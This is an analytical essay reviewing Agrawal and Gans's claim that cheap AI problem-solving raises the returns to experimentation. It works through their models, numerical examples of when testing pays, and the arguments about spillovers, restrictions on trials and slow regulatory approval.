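# Agrawal and Gans on transformative AI and rising returns to experimentation

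## The essay, its authors and the idea of a genius supply shock

In December 2025 the economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans argued in *Transformative AI and the Increase in Returns to Experimentation* that artificial intelligence will soon make expert problem-solving cheap and plentiful, while companies and regulators will be slow to find out which of its solutions work. Running experiments therefore becomes more valuable, but they expect too few of them. To remedy this, they propose regulatory sandboxes and regulatory holidays, which let firms try things under looser rules for a time.

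Agrawal and Gans are both professors at the University of Toronto and are listed together as contributors to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). John McHale and Alexander Oettl, who have worked with Agrawal on separate models of how AI changes the demand for testing, did not write this essay. The volume contains 21 essays, with contributors including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar. Project Liberty Institute's press release *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025) lists the Agrawal and Gans essay under macroeconomic impacts.

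A second book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, has nearly the same name and several of the same contributors, so the two are easy to confuse. It is from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, and grew out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025. Agrawal edited it with Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* covers all sixteen of the NBER papers, and the essay on experimentation is not among them. Agrawal and Gans instead contributed a mathematical model, written with Avi Goldfarb. NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations, so an essay recommending regulatory holidays would not have fitted.

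Agrawal has some personal interest in the subject. His October 2025 disclosures, which NBER reproduces, include a paid post as director of the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme for seed-stage companies, and shares in technology firms. Such companies would probably gain from lighter rules on experiments. That is a reason to examine the policy proposals more closely, but it has no bearing on whether the economics is right.

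### What the terms mean

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines transformative AI as technology that could bring economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but with far greater speed and scope. Because the definition is based on economic effects, a very intelligent system could fail to qualify.

A supply shock is a sudden change in how much of something is available. Economists usually apply the term to things like oil, but Agrawal and Gans apply it to talent. In a passage that the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes on his blog, they describe a "genius supply shock" of "abundant, cheap, and fast agents that can outperform human beings across many domains". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself. Agrawal and Gans do not expect the shock to produce economic growth automatically. They write that "much of the new problem-solving capacity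 sits idle" in the short run, because firms have fixed contracts, fixed workflows and limited capacity for checking proposals.

Agrawal and Gans use "experiment" to mean any trial that shows whether a proposed use or solution works in practice, including trials outside the laboratory. Their examples are pilots (small trial runs), audits, and A/B tests, in which a firm gives two versions of something to two groups and compares the results. In the passages Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they say firms need such trials because an AI's solution can look persuasive on paper and then fail in production. The data may be poor, or the people who have to use the solution may not behave as the AI assumed.

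### What makes a genius

In the NBER model in *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), a genius is someone who can work out an answer from first principles, while a routine worker has to reason from what people already know. The paper starts from a story in which the mathematician John von Neumann does the former. He is asked how far a fly travels at fifteen miles an hour as it shuttles between two cyclists, who start twenty miles apart and ride towards each other at ten miles an hour until they meet. The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers fifteen miles. Von Neumann gave the answer at once, and when the questioner supposed that he knew the trick, he replied that he had summed the infinite series.

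Agrawal and Gans model every question a firm might face as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The firm knows only the answer to the question in the middle. Answers vary randomly along the line (formally, they follow a Brownian motion), so the known answer is a good guess for nearby questions but gets less reliable with distance. The variance of the guess equals *d*, the question's distance from the middle.

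A perfect answer is worth 1, an error costs its square divided by a number *q*, and declining to answer is worth 0. The two kinds of worker then produce the following value:

- A routine worker offers the known answer as a guess, which is worth 1 − *d*/*q* on average. This falls in a straight line and reaches zero at distance *q*, and beyond that point the worker does better to decline.
- A genius finds the exact answer at any distance, but the effort costs *ηd*², where *η* measures how hard it is to create new knowledge. The answer is worth 1 − *ηd*² after that cost.

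An AI genius is like a human one, except that its cost parameter, *η*<sub>AI</sub>, may be higher and the supply of AI geniuses has no limit. The table gives the value of an answer at three distances, using the illustrative values *q* = 0.25, *η* = 2 and *η*<sub>AI</sub> = 3.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
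| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.813 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If there is no AI and human geniuses are scarce, a manager should send them where they most improve on what a routine worker would achieve. Close to the known answer they add only about 0.2, because the routine worker is already nearly right. At the far end of the line they add 0.5. The largest gain, 0.875, is at distance 0.25, the limit of routine workers' competence, so the manager should assign geniuses to questions there before the hardest ones.

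The main result has an exception when *η* is greater than 1/(2*q*²), because the best use of a genius then moves inside the routine workers' territory. But Agrawal and colleagues also assume that *η* is at most 4, so that geniuses can handle the whole line. Both conditions can hold only when routine workers can already deal with more than about 71 percent of all questions, so the main result holds over most of the range.

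Agrawal and colleagues assume that when AI geniuses arrive, contracts and habits keep routine workers on the same questions in the short run. The advantage of a human genius over an AI one is (*η*<sub>AI</sub> − *η*)*d*², which grows with distance, so the manager moves human geniuses to the most distant questions. AI geniuses get the nearer questions that human geniuses used to handle, plus questions that nobody answered before.

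In the long run the manager reassigns everybody, and routine workers may lose all their work. Agrawal and colleagues say in their abstract that this may happen if AI's efficiency approaches that of human geniuses, but their own algebra requires only that *η*<sub>AI</sub> be no more than 1/*q*², which is a much weaker condition. With the numbers in the table that limit is 16, so an AI genius could have eight times the human cost parameter and still replace every routine worker. The condition means that an AI's answer must be worth at least zero at distance *q*, the point where routine workers give up. Any AI that can add value on even one question beyond that point will therefore take over all the questions within it. Displacement comes close to following from the definition of an AI genius, which makes the result less informative than it looks.

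Agrawal and Gans make much the same argument in the essay, without the algebra. As Wladawsky-Berger reports, AI at first mostly substitutes for human geniuses, because firms have not yet reorganised and can use it only on a small set of frontier problems. Later, as solutions get cheaper, it becomes worthwhile for firms to use AI on work they once treated as routine or left undone. Agrawal and Gans call this "task reclassification".

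The model leaves out two things that matter for the essay. One is the cost of putting AI to work. The model puts no price on compute (the processing power that AI runs on) or on the effort of preparing a task. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, his published comment on the paper, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) shows that the outcome depends on the cost of preparing tasks. Let *z* be the chance that an AI working alone solves a problem whose solution is worth 1, and let *C* be the cost of turning a messy need into a task that an AI can attempt, including specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. If *C* is below *z*, entrepreneurs profit from creating new tasks and keep creating them until compute is scarce again. The price of compute settles at *z* − *C*, and human time still has value because it saves compute. If *C* is at least *z*, nobody creates new tasks,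 spare compute becomes worthless, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

Garicano argues that routine workers become redundant only when three conditions all hold: AI can work without any human involvement, there is more compute than tasks for it to do, and new tasks are expensive to define. His example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI model was beating them on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs, because liability and the variety of real cases still kept a person in every position. I find this more convincing as an account of how displacement can stall than as a forecast, because the first condition could be met as AI improves.

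The model also omits error. A genius in it always produces the exact answer, so nobody has a reason to test the answers. The model can explain who does what once genius is cheap, but the case for more experiments needs a separate argument.

### Whether the supply is arriving

Agrawal and Gans based their premise on a forecast and an exam. The forecast came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 he described a coming "country of geniuses in a datacenter", each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The NBER volume's editors take the phrase to mean millions of systems, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Because Anthropic sells AI, the forecast was better evidence of what the laboratories were aiming at than of what they would achieve.

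The exam was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of roughly 3,000 difficult questions on subjects from analytic philosophy to rocket engineering. When researchers gave it to six leading models in 2024, the best got 8.3 percent right. By March 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger, a few models were scoring above 40 percent. By August the top score on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, was 55.5 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The firm now lists the exam as a legacy evaluation in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology.

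Agrawal and Gans call the exam's questions "long-form and open-ended" and compare it to a doctoral qualifying exam combined with an oral defence. This is wrong, because the questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and each has a known answer that a computer can check. The mistake matters because a high score shows that AI can solve problems with known answers, while the essay is about problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

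Results from the autumn of 2026 are better evidence, since they concern questions that were open. With them, the "genius" in genius supply shock is no longer speculative for some problems in mathematics and physics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it that month in "The Mathocalypse". In November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

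However, AI proposals are unusually easy to test in mathematics. OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. A hospital has no such program for testing an AI's plan to reorganise its wards.

"Cheap" and "fast" are also fairly accurate. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to the new models and $40 per million that the models generate, and it sells an optional mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster. The cost of solving a problem depends on how many tokens it takes, and a hard problem can take a great many. Still, the models are generally available on terms that no firm could ever have gotten from human experts.

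The weakest part of the premise is "across many domains". Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on work in commercially valuable fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best scored 12 percent. They made the benchmark hard on purpose, so the score is little guide to how models do on ordinary professional work, but it does mean that models still can't solve many valuable problems.

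AI models can also be unreliable on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than it did with text. These results depart from the NBER model, in which AI gives exact answers, but they support Agrawal and Gans's case because a firm cannot infer from a model's success on a hard problem that it will get an easy one right, and so has to try it on the work in question.

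## Why cheap problem-solving can make testing more valuable

Agrawal and Gans's case for experiments starts from the fact that a firm cannot take an AI's answers on trust. It has four premises:

1. AI makes proposals cheap and plentiful.
2. A proposal that looks persuasive can still fail because of the data, the organisation's governance or the people involved.
3. Only a trial shows which proposals work.
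4. Validation capacity (the staff, data, facilities and procedures available for testing proposals before use) grows slowly.

Agrawal and Gans conclude that many proposals will remain untested and that the returns to experimentation will rise. Those returns are the expected gain from running one more experiment, minus its cost.

The search for materials that remove carbon dioxide from the air shows how a persuasive proposal can run into trouble. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe in *AI in Science* (2026) how scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model for screening candidate materials. Critics then questioned whether the candidates could bind carbon dioxide well enough. One of the researchers replied that the team had never meant to identify new materials conclusively. That is fair, but the candidates still need to be tested. Failures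 of governance are harder to foresee. An AI's plan for a hospital could be right about the number of beds and still fail because no manager has the authority to move nurses between wards.

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and an engineer can reject some designs on paper, so a trial is not always necessary. The argument requires only that a trial is often the cheapest reliable check, which is plausible for anything that depends on how customers, patients or staff behave.

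Wladawsky-Berger supports the claim that validation capacity grows slowly with the history of steam and electricity, which took a long time to change the economy because firms first had to redesign their processes and retrain their workers. This history makes slow adjustment likely in general, but it doesn't show that testing is the slow part. Drug development provides more direct evidence. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) writes that clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion, and argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from designing molecules to validating them.

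### Task substitution and task reclassification

Agrawal and Gans expect firms to find uses for AI in two ways. The first is task substitution, in which AI takes over steps in existing work. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they expect this to happen first where the data are already codified and the institution's rules let people act on the AI's output. The second is task reclassification, described above, which also covers problems that firms had left alone as too difficult or too small. For instance, a supermarket chain would probably never pay an expert to redesign the deliveries to a single shop, but it could have a cheap AI do it for all 500 of its shops.

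Firms need more testing as AI use shifts from substitution to reclassification. When AI takes over an existing task, the firm usually has some record of how well people did it and can compare AI's performance with theirs. For a newly reclassified task, there may be no record, so the firm has to produce the evidence itself. It also has to experiment to find out which tasks are worth reclassifying.

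### A worked example

Cheap proposals do not always make testing more valuable, because it depends on how likely the proposals are to succeed. The following example is an illustration and not Agrawal and Gans's own. Suppose that a successful proposal is worth 100 to a firm, that a failure costs 50 if the firm has adopted it, and that a test costs 10 and always gives the right answer. If *p* is the chance of success, the firm can choose between:

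- testing first and adopting only what works, which is worth 100*p* − 10 on average
- adopting the proposal untested, which is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*)
- doing nothing, which is worth 0.

The net value of the test is the gain from testing first, minus the gain from whichever alternative is better.

| Chance of success | Test first | Adopt untested | Better alternative to testing | Net value of the test |
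|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −20 | Do nothing (0) | 10 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 0 | Either (0) | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 25 | Adopt untested (25) | 15 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 70 | Adopt untested (70) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 85 | 92.5 | Adopt untested (92.5) | −7.5 |

When *p* is below 1/3, the firm would not adopt the proposal without testing it. A test is valuable because it may reveal a success the firm would otherwise miss, which becomes more likely as proposals improve. Above 1/3, the firm would adopt the proposal anyway, so a test can only save it from a failure, which becomes less likely as proposals improve. Better AI therefore raises the value of testing at first and then lowers it.

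The point at which better AI starts to make testing less valuable depends on the stakes. If a success is worth *V*, a failure costs *L* and a test costs *c*, testing is most valuable when the probability of success, *p*, equals *L*/(*V* + *L*), and it is no longer worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*. With *V* = 100 and *c* = 10, raising *L* from 50 to 500 moves the peak from 0.33 to 0.83, and testing remains worthwhile until *p* reaches 0.98. Where failures are very costly, as in a hospital or a power station, AI could improve a great deal before it made tests less valuable.

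The number of proposals matters as well. If the firm can run five tests a month and has only five proposals, the capacity for a sixth test is worth nothing. If AI supplies 100 proposals, each with a 0.2 chance of success, a sixth test is worth 10, even though the proposals are no better. The 95 proposals that the firm can't test sit idle, as Agrawal and Gans predict, because adopting one untested would lose 20 on average. But if the chance of success were 0.5, the firm would gain 25 on average from each proposal it adopted untested, so none would sit idle.

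Agrawal and Gans's conclusion therefore also requires that AI's proposals be good enough to be worth testing but too unreliable to use untested.

### When better predictions lead to fewer tests

An earlier paper, *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), studies a version of this problem. It models innovation as a costly search in several stages. An innovator, such as a drug company, faces *N* untried combinations, of which *G* would work. In the basic model, AI only predicts each combination's chance of success and ranks them, and the innovator decides how far down the ranking to test. This AI can be wrong, unlike the AI geniuses in *Genius on Demand*.

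The combination ranked *r* has this chance of success:

*p*(*r*) = 1 / (1 + *K*e<sup>*β*(*r* − *G* − 1)</sup>), where *K* = (*N* − *G*)/*G*

The parameter *β* measures how good the predictions are. At *β* = 0 the ranking is useless because every combination has the same chance of success, *G*/*N*. As *β* grows, the chances of the top *G* combinations approach 1 and those of the rest approach 0. A success is worth 1 and each test costs *c*.

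The effect of better predictions on the number of tests depends on whether the innovations compete with one another. If they are independent, like drugs that suit different groups of patients, the innovator tests every combination with a chance of success of at least *c*. Better predictions bring more combinations up to that threshold, as long as a combination picked at random would not be worth testing. With 1,000 combinations, of which 10 work, and a test cost of 0.1, raising *β* from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the number of tests from three to seven. The number never exceeds ten, because a perfect ranking would put the ten successes at the top.

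If the innovations are perfect substitutes, one success is enough, so a further test is useful only if all the earlier ones fail. When the innovator must choose the whole batch in advance, better predictions can increase or reduce the number of tests. Suppose again that each test costs 0.1. If the leading candidates each have a 0.05 chance of success, none is worth testing. At 0.3 each, the innovator tests four, since the fourth has a 0.103 chance of being the first to succeed and the fifth only 0.072. At 0.9 each, the innovator tests only one. The number of tests also rises and then falls in the worked example above, but here it falls because one success makes the other candidates redundant.

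When the innovator can test one candidate at a time and stop at the first success, better predictions can raise or lower the expected number of tests. They make an early success more likely, but they also make it worth searching for longer if the early tests fail. They can also move riskier candidates up the testing order. A candidate's priority in this kind of search is its payoff minus *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of a test and *p* is the candidate's chance of success. With *c* = 0.1, a candidate that pays 1 with probability 0.5 ties with one that pays 1.3 with probability 0.2, as both score 0.8. If AI raises the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.25, the second candidate moves ahead, 0.9 to 0.83, even though its probability rose by less.

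Agrawal and colleagues' result for independent innovations depends on the assumption that the law requires the final test, so an innovator can never take a promising candidate straight to market. In the worked example, this assumption would remove the option of adopting without a test. Testing would then be worth 100*p* − 10 at every *p*, and its value would keep rising with *p*, although at high *p* the firm would be paying more for permission than for information. Better predictions should therefore raise demand for tests most reliably where the law requires them, as with new medicines. A software company that can release products untested could respond to better predictions by testing less.

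The model also covers longer pipelines, where an imperfect screen comes before the final test, such as an animal study before a clinical trial. Poor screens discourage innovators from starting. If a screen costs 0.05, the final test costs 0.2 and the screen is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, a candidate needs at least a 9.5 percent chance of success to be worth screening. If the screen is wrong 30 percent of the time, the candidate needs 17.7 percent. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually replace some screens by predicting, for example, whether a drug is toxic. Better AI would then reduce the number of intermediate tests while sending more candidates to the final test.

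### How fields differ

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, generating designs and testing them. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get overall scientific productivity, which gives a simple version of rising returns to experimentation. Design productivity is the chance that a test succeeds, so if AI doubles it, each test produces twice as many discoveries and each discovery takes half as many tests on average. The value of a test can therefore rise while the number of tests needed per discovery falls.

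The slow stage varies by field. In materials science, AI can propose millions of structures, but somebody still has to make and measure them, which is expensive even though robotic laboratories are speeding it up. In machine learning, the design is code, which researchers can test by running it thousands of times a day. Mathematicians can verify proofs with a proof checker. The shortage of validation capacity that Agrawal and Gans describe should therefore be worst where a test needs physical materials or human subjects.

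Biology provides some evidence that demand for testing increases when proposals become easier to produce. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, replaced years of laboratory work with a quick calculation. A 2024 study by Cavalli, which Agrawal and colleagues cite, found that specialist laboratories responded by hiring more biologists to validate and interpret the predictions. This is close to what Agrawal and Gans predict, though it concerns one tool in one field. It also shows that laboratories can expand validation when they have the money and can find the people.

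### Rival accounts of the bottleneck

Testing may not be the main limit on AI's contribution to research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats testing as one of many research tasks and argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the slowest tasks limit overall progress. Estimates for hundreds of fields suggest that in a typical one, overall progress behaves like a harmonic mean of the tasks' speeds. If two equally important tasks both run at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

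Jones assumes that a third of research spending currently goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If these inputs became infinitely productive but people kept all their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If machines also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would be four times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent it would be 225 times as fast. These are initial effects for a fixed research budget. They imply that how many tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do each one. Jones expects only modest gains in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

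This differs from the four-stage model in *AI in Science*, where doubling design productivity doubles output no matter how slow testing is. Jones's version seems closer to the truth for medicine, since even a large supply of excellent molecules can't shorten a ten-year trial. It also supports a broader form of Agrawal and Gans's claim. With infinitely productive machines, progress is 9 times its starting speed when half of human tasks are automated and 36 times when three-quarters are, so each remaining bottleneck becomes more valuable to remove. But the remaining bottleneck could just as well be choosing the right question or getting access to data.

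Garicano asks instead whether compute or problems are scarce. In his model, people create new tasks only if preparing one, including verification, costs less than the AI's chance of solving it (a solution is worth 1). Suppose the chance is 0.6, verification costs 0.3 and everything else costs 0.4. The total cost of 0.7 is too high, so nobody creates new tasks and spare compute is worthless. If verification falls to 0.1, the total falls to 0.5, and creating tasks is profitable until compute becomes scarce. Cheaper testing would thus put idle AI to use, as Agrawal and Gans hope. But in this model, cheaper data or clearer liability would work just as well, and once compute is scarce, more validation capacity alone would not be enough.

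Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human attention is the bottleneck. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute and knowledge accumulate, with the cost of verifying the result. Verification costs less when the verifier has a lot of experience, and more when expert wages are high or errors take a long time to show up. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years. They expect AI to take on more and more work that people cannot afford to verify.

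They also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because AI is replacing the junior work through which people gain experience. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their prediction, but it would take many years to find out whether having fewer juniors leads to worse verifiers.

Agrawal and Gans expect unverified work to go unused, whereas Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use it anyway and leave others to bear some of the risk. Both can happen in the worked example. Firms hold back untested proposals that would lose them money on average and release those that would make money, even if testing them first would have been better. Since a firm counts only its own losses from failure, it may release proposals that are too risky for everyone else.

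Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. This is a good reason to run experiments rather than rely on review. An A/B test measures what customers do, so its result does not depend on whether an expert or another AI finds the proposal convincing. The outcome still takes time to appear, and somebody has to choose the right outcome to measure.

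### Whether AI also makes experiments cheaper

If AI reduces the cost of experiments as well as proposals, validation capacity may grow faster than Agrawal and Gans expect. In the worked example, cutting the cost of a test from 10 to 2 widens the range of success probabilities that make testing worthwhile from 0.1–0.8 to 0.02–0.96. The shortage of tests eases, although the return on each test rises.

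Some laboratories already automate part of the work. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal and colleagues describe systems in which AI picks the most promising candidates, robots test them, and the results improve the AI's next predictions. An early system, Adam, generated hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments itself. Materials scientists quoted in the paper expect that if such systems work well, the bottleneck will move from testing to the AI, the opposite of what Agrawal and Gans predict.

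Carrying out a whole research project has been harder for AI. Jones cites PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best model completed 21 percent of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of current ability.

Somebody also has to interpret the results. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues expect that chemists will still have to distinguish a material's real structure from artefacts of the robots' instruments. A firm that lets AI run its experiments may therefore have to check the results as well as the proposals, using some of the validation capacity it hoped to save.

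Some experiments also take time that automation cannot save. AI could help design a clinical trial, recruit patients and analyse the data, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the patients recovered.

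## Why firms and regulators may experiment too little

High returns to experimentation do not by themselves justify government help. If a test is worth more to a firm than it costs, the firm has good reason to run it unaided. A case for policy has to explain why firms or regulators would pass up tests that are worth running for society as a whole. Agrawal and Gans expect this to happen, and write that without intervention "private actors will underinvest in experimentation, and regulators will learn too slowly". Wladawsky-Berger reports three reasons from their essay:

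- Firms may keep what they learn about new uses of AI to themselves, so the knowledge spreads slowly.
- Worries about safety, misinformation, jobs and alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend) may lead to restrictions on trials.
- Backlogs and cautious officials may delay approval in fields such as health care and finance.

### What one firm's trial is worth to others

Suppose ten supermarket chains could all use AI to plan their deliveries, but none knows which method works. A trial costs 10 and would reveal a method that saves each chain 4. If the other nine can copy the result, the chain that runs the trial loses 6, while the ten together gain 30. Each chain would rather let another go first, so the trial may never happen. The 36 that the other nine would save is an information spillover, a benefit from one firm's experiment that nobody pays that firm for. *Cognitive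 Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) credits the economist Paul Romer with the general point that markets supply too little knowledge of this kind.

Now suppose the chain can hide its method for a year and win business worth 8 from its rivals. Its gain rises to 12, so it runs the trial. The 8 is only a transfer from the other chains, but they can start saving 4 each once the secret gets out. If the government forced the chain to publish at once, it would lose the 8 and cancel the trial, leaving the other chains with no method to copy. It would work better to pay the chain a little over 8 to publish, to make up for the lost business, or to have the ten chains split the trial's cost at 1 each.

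There is a tension in the essay's argument, because Agrawal and Gans blame secrecy for slow learning, while the usual argument for underinvestment assumes that results leak. Secrecy encourages firms to run trials that leaks would discourage, but it also leads them to repeat one another's work. If all ten chains in the example tested the same method in private, they would spend 100 to learn what one could have learned for 10. An economy can have both problems, and a rule that reduces one may make the other worse.

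Know-how is hard to keep secret because employees change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites an estimate by Tambe and Hitt that a firm hiring experienced IT workers from IT-intensive organisations can gain the equivalent of 20 to 30 percent of what those organisations earned on their own IT investment. Much AI expertise is also learned on the job, so it probably spreads similarly, though only to firms that can attract the people who have it.

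There is also direct evidence that firms lack useful information about one another. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning report a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups. They told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised production around AI, and those startups found 44 percent more uses for it. This supports the claim that the knowledge spreads too slowly. But the researchers were able to collect the examples, so secrecy cannot have been the whole problem. Some firms may not have looked, or may not have seen how another firm's idea applied to them.

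### Restrictions on trials

As AI becomes more capable, people may worry about it more, and governments may respond by restricting trials. The restrictions can then perpetuate themselves, because fewer trials produce less evidence about whether the worries were justified. This is inefficient only if the blocked trials would probably have done more good than harm, which is far from certain because a trial can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

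Whether regulators could get the evidence in some other way also matters. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examined proposals to delay AI until people understand its harms. He found that whether delay is justified depends on how regulators learn about those harms. Learning from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because the harms come to light sooner.

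The argument is weaker for harms that laboratory tests can detect. These tests can show whether a model will explain how to make a poison, so regulators can find out before customers use it. It's much harder to predict in a laboratory how AI will affect employment at a bank. Concern about jobs may therefore be a weaker reason to block trials than concern about dangerous capabilities, though Agrawal and Gans list both.

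Worries about jobs can also obstruct trials from inside a firm. The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes workers resisting the use of generative AI for tasks they enjoyed. It recommends starting with bottlenecks that both workers and employers want to remove. A manager can do this without any change in the law.

### Slow approval

Backlogs reduce demand for AI because a hospital has little use for a plan it cannot get permission to carry out. Officials may also be more cautious than the public interest requires. In the earlier worked example, a success was worth 100 and a failure cost 50, so a proposal with a 0.8 chance of success was worth 70 on average. An official who gets blamed for failures but gets no credit for successes counts only the expected loss of 10, and would refuse the proposal even if its chance of success rose to 0.95.

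Rules can also slow learning. Georgetown Law (2025) describes regulators' tools as reactive, poorly suited to experimentation and likely to produce results that are hard to revisit as information changes. Its proposals nevertheless include letting regulators act sooner and requiring "beneficial friction" at key points in digital systems, so believing that regulators learn too slowly is compatible with wanting more regulation.

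Agrawal and Gans's argument holds only if the extra delay adds too little safety to be worthwhile. But some decisions are hard to reverse, and a slow review may catch failures that a quick one would miss. Even Amodei, whose company would probably gain from faster approvals, accepts that policy often moves slowly for good reasons, because governments have grave powers. A backlog may also exist only because an agency has too few staff, in which case it needs to hire more people and can keep its standards.

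### When delay is the normal cost of change

Slow adoption of a new technology is a failure only if faster adoption would bring more benefit than it cost, including the cost of reorganising.

In "The Productivity J-Curve", the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain one reason for delay. A firm pays immediately for the redesign and retraining that a major new technology requires, but official statistics mostly do not count the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, like the letter J, even if the firm is making the right decisions.

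McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a curve in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and the gains came later. Older businesses had the largest losses. Spillovers within firms reduced the losses. This is relevant to the supermarket example because a company with many plants can use the result of one trial in all of them, so it has less reason to underinvest than a company with a single plant.

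These data predate the spread of generative AI, but firms seem to be going through a similar adjustment now. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of how businesses use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, concludes that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work and that adoption is only the start of deployment.

In the Senate testimony *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) recounts that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the change was complete only in the 1940s. The old factories had a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electricity made other layouts possible, but the largest gains came only after manufacturers learned to reorganise production around it, so a factory owner with a working steam engine could sensibly have waited.

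Profit can explain much of the delay in adopting a new technology, as it did with hybrid corn. In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches asked why farmers in some American regions adopted hybrid corn much later than farmers elsewhere in the country. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, so seed companies had to develop separate varieties for different growing conditions. Griliches distinguished the wait for suitable seed from the time farmers took to adopt it once they could buy it. Seed companies tended to go first to the regions where they expected the best market, and farmers switched faster where the new seed raised their profits most.

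AI also needs local adaptation, because a system that works in one hospital may not suit another's records or staff. By Griliches's reasoning, slow adoption is not a sign of failure where the gains are small. But research can be underfunded even when adoption proceeds at a sensible speed. In the introduction to an NBER volume on agricultural research, Moser (2021) reports Griliches's estimate that research on new corn hybrids earned a return of around 40 percent. This average doesn't prove that further research would have earned as much, but it makes underinvestment plausible.

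Slow adoption is sometimes partly the result of market failures. Rinehart cites Daniel Gross's study of the farm tractor, which spread through the Wheat Belt in the 1920s but took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs. Gross argues that market failures in research can delay more general versions of a technology, and so slow its adoption.

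Firms may also wait because AI keeps improving. Harvard's D^3 Institute warns that firms that commit to one AI provider too early may be locked into the wrong platform within a year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models the choice between deploying AI, piloting it and waiting as a real option, meaning a chance to invest later without an obligation to. It cites Ross and colleagues, who found that uncertainty can increase research spending when firms are well placed to learn. A firm might therefore run many pilots while putting off full deployment, so low deployment is weak evidence that firms experiment too little.

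### Who pays for trials inside a firm

Spillovers also arise between colleagues. When one employee spends time working out how to use AI for a task, everyone else in the organisation can use the result.

*AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here’s How to Support Them* (Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg, 2026), a notice published by NYU Stern, describes a two-year field study of this problem at two American organisations. It calls them NE Health, an academic medical centre where staff used generative AI to write discharge summaries that patients could understand, and LegalCo, a corporate law firm where staff worked on legal research. Both gave employees training and a secure environment for tests, but the experts had to experiment on top of demanding workloads.

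LegalCo has three organisation-wide AI tools in use, while NE Health has 141, according to MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026). More than 80 percent of the experts at LegalCo eventually dropped out. The researchers found no meaningful differences between the two organisations in technology, readiness for AI, regulatory constraints or the suitability of the problems.

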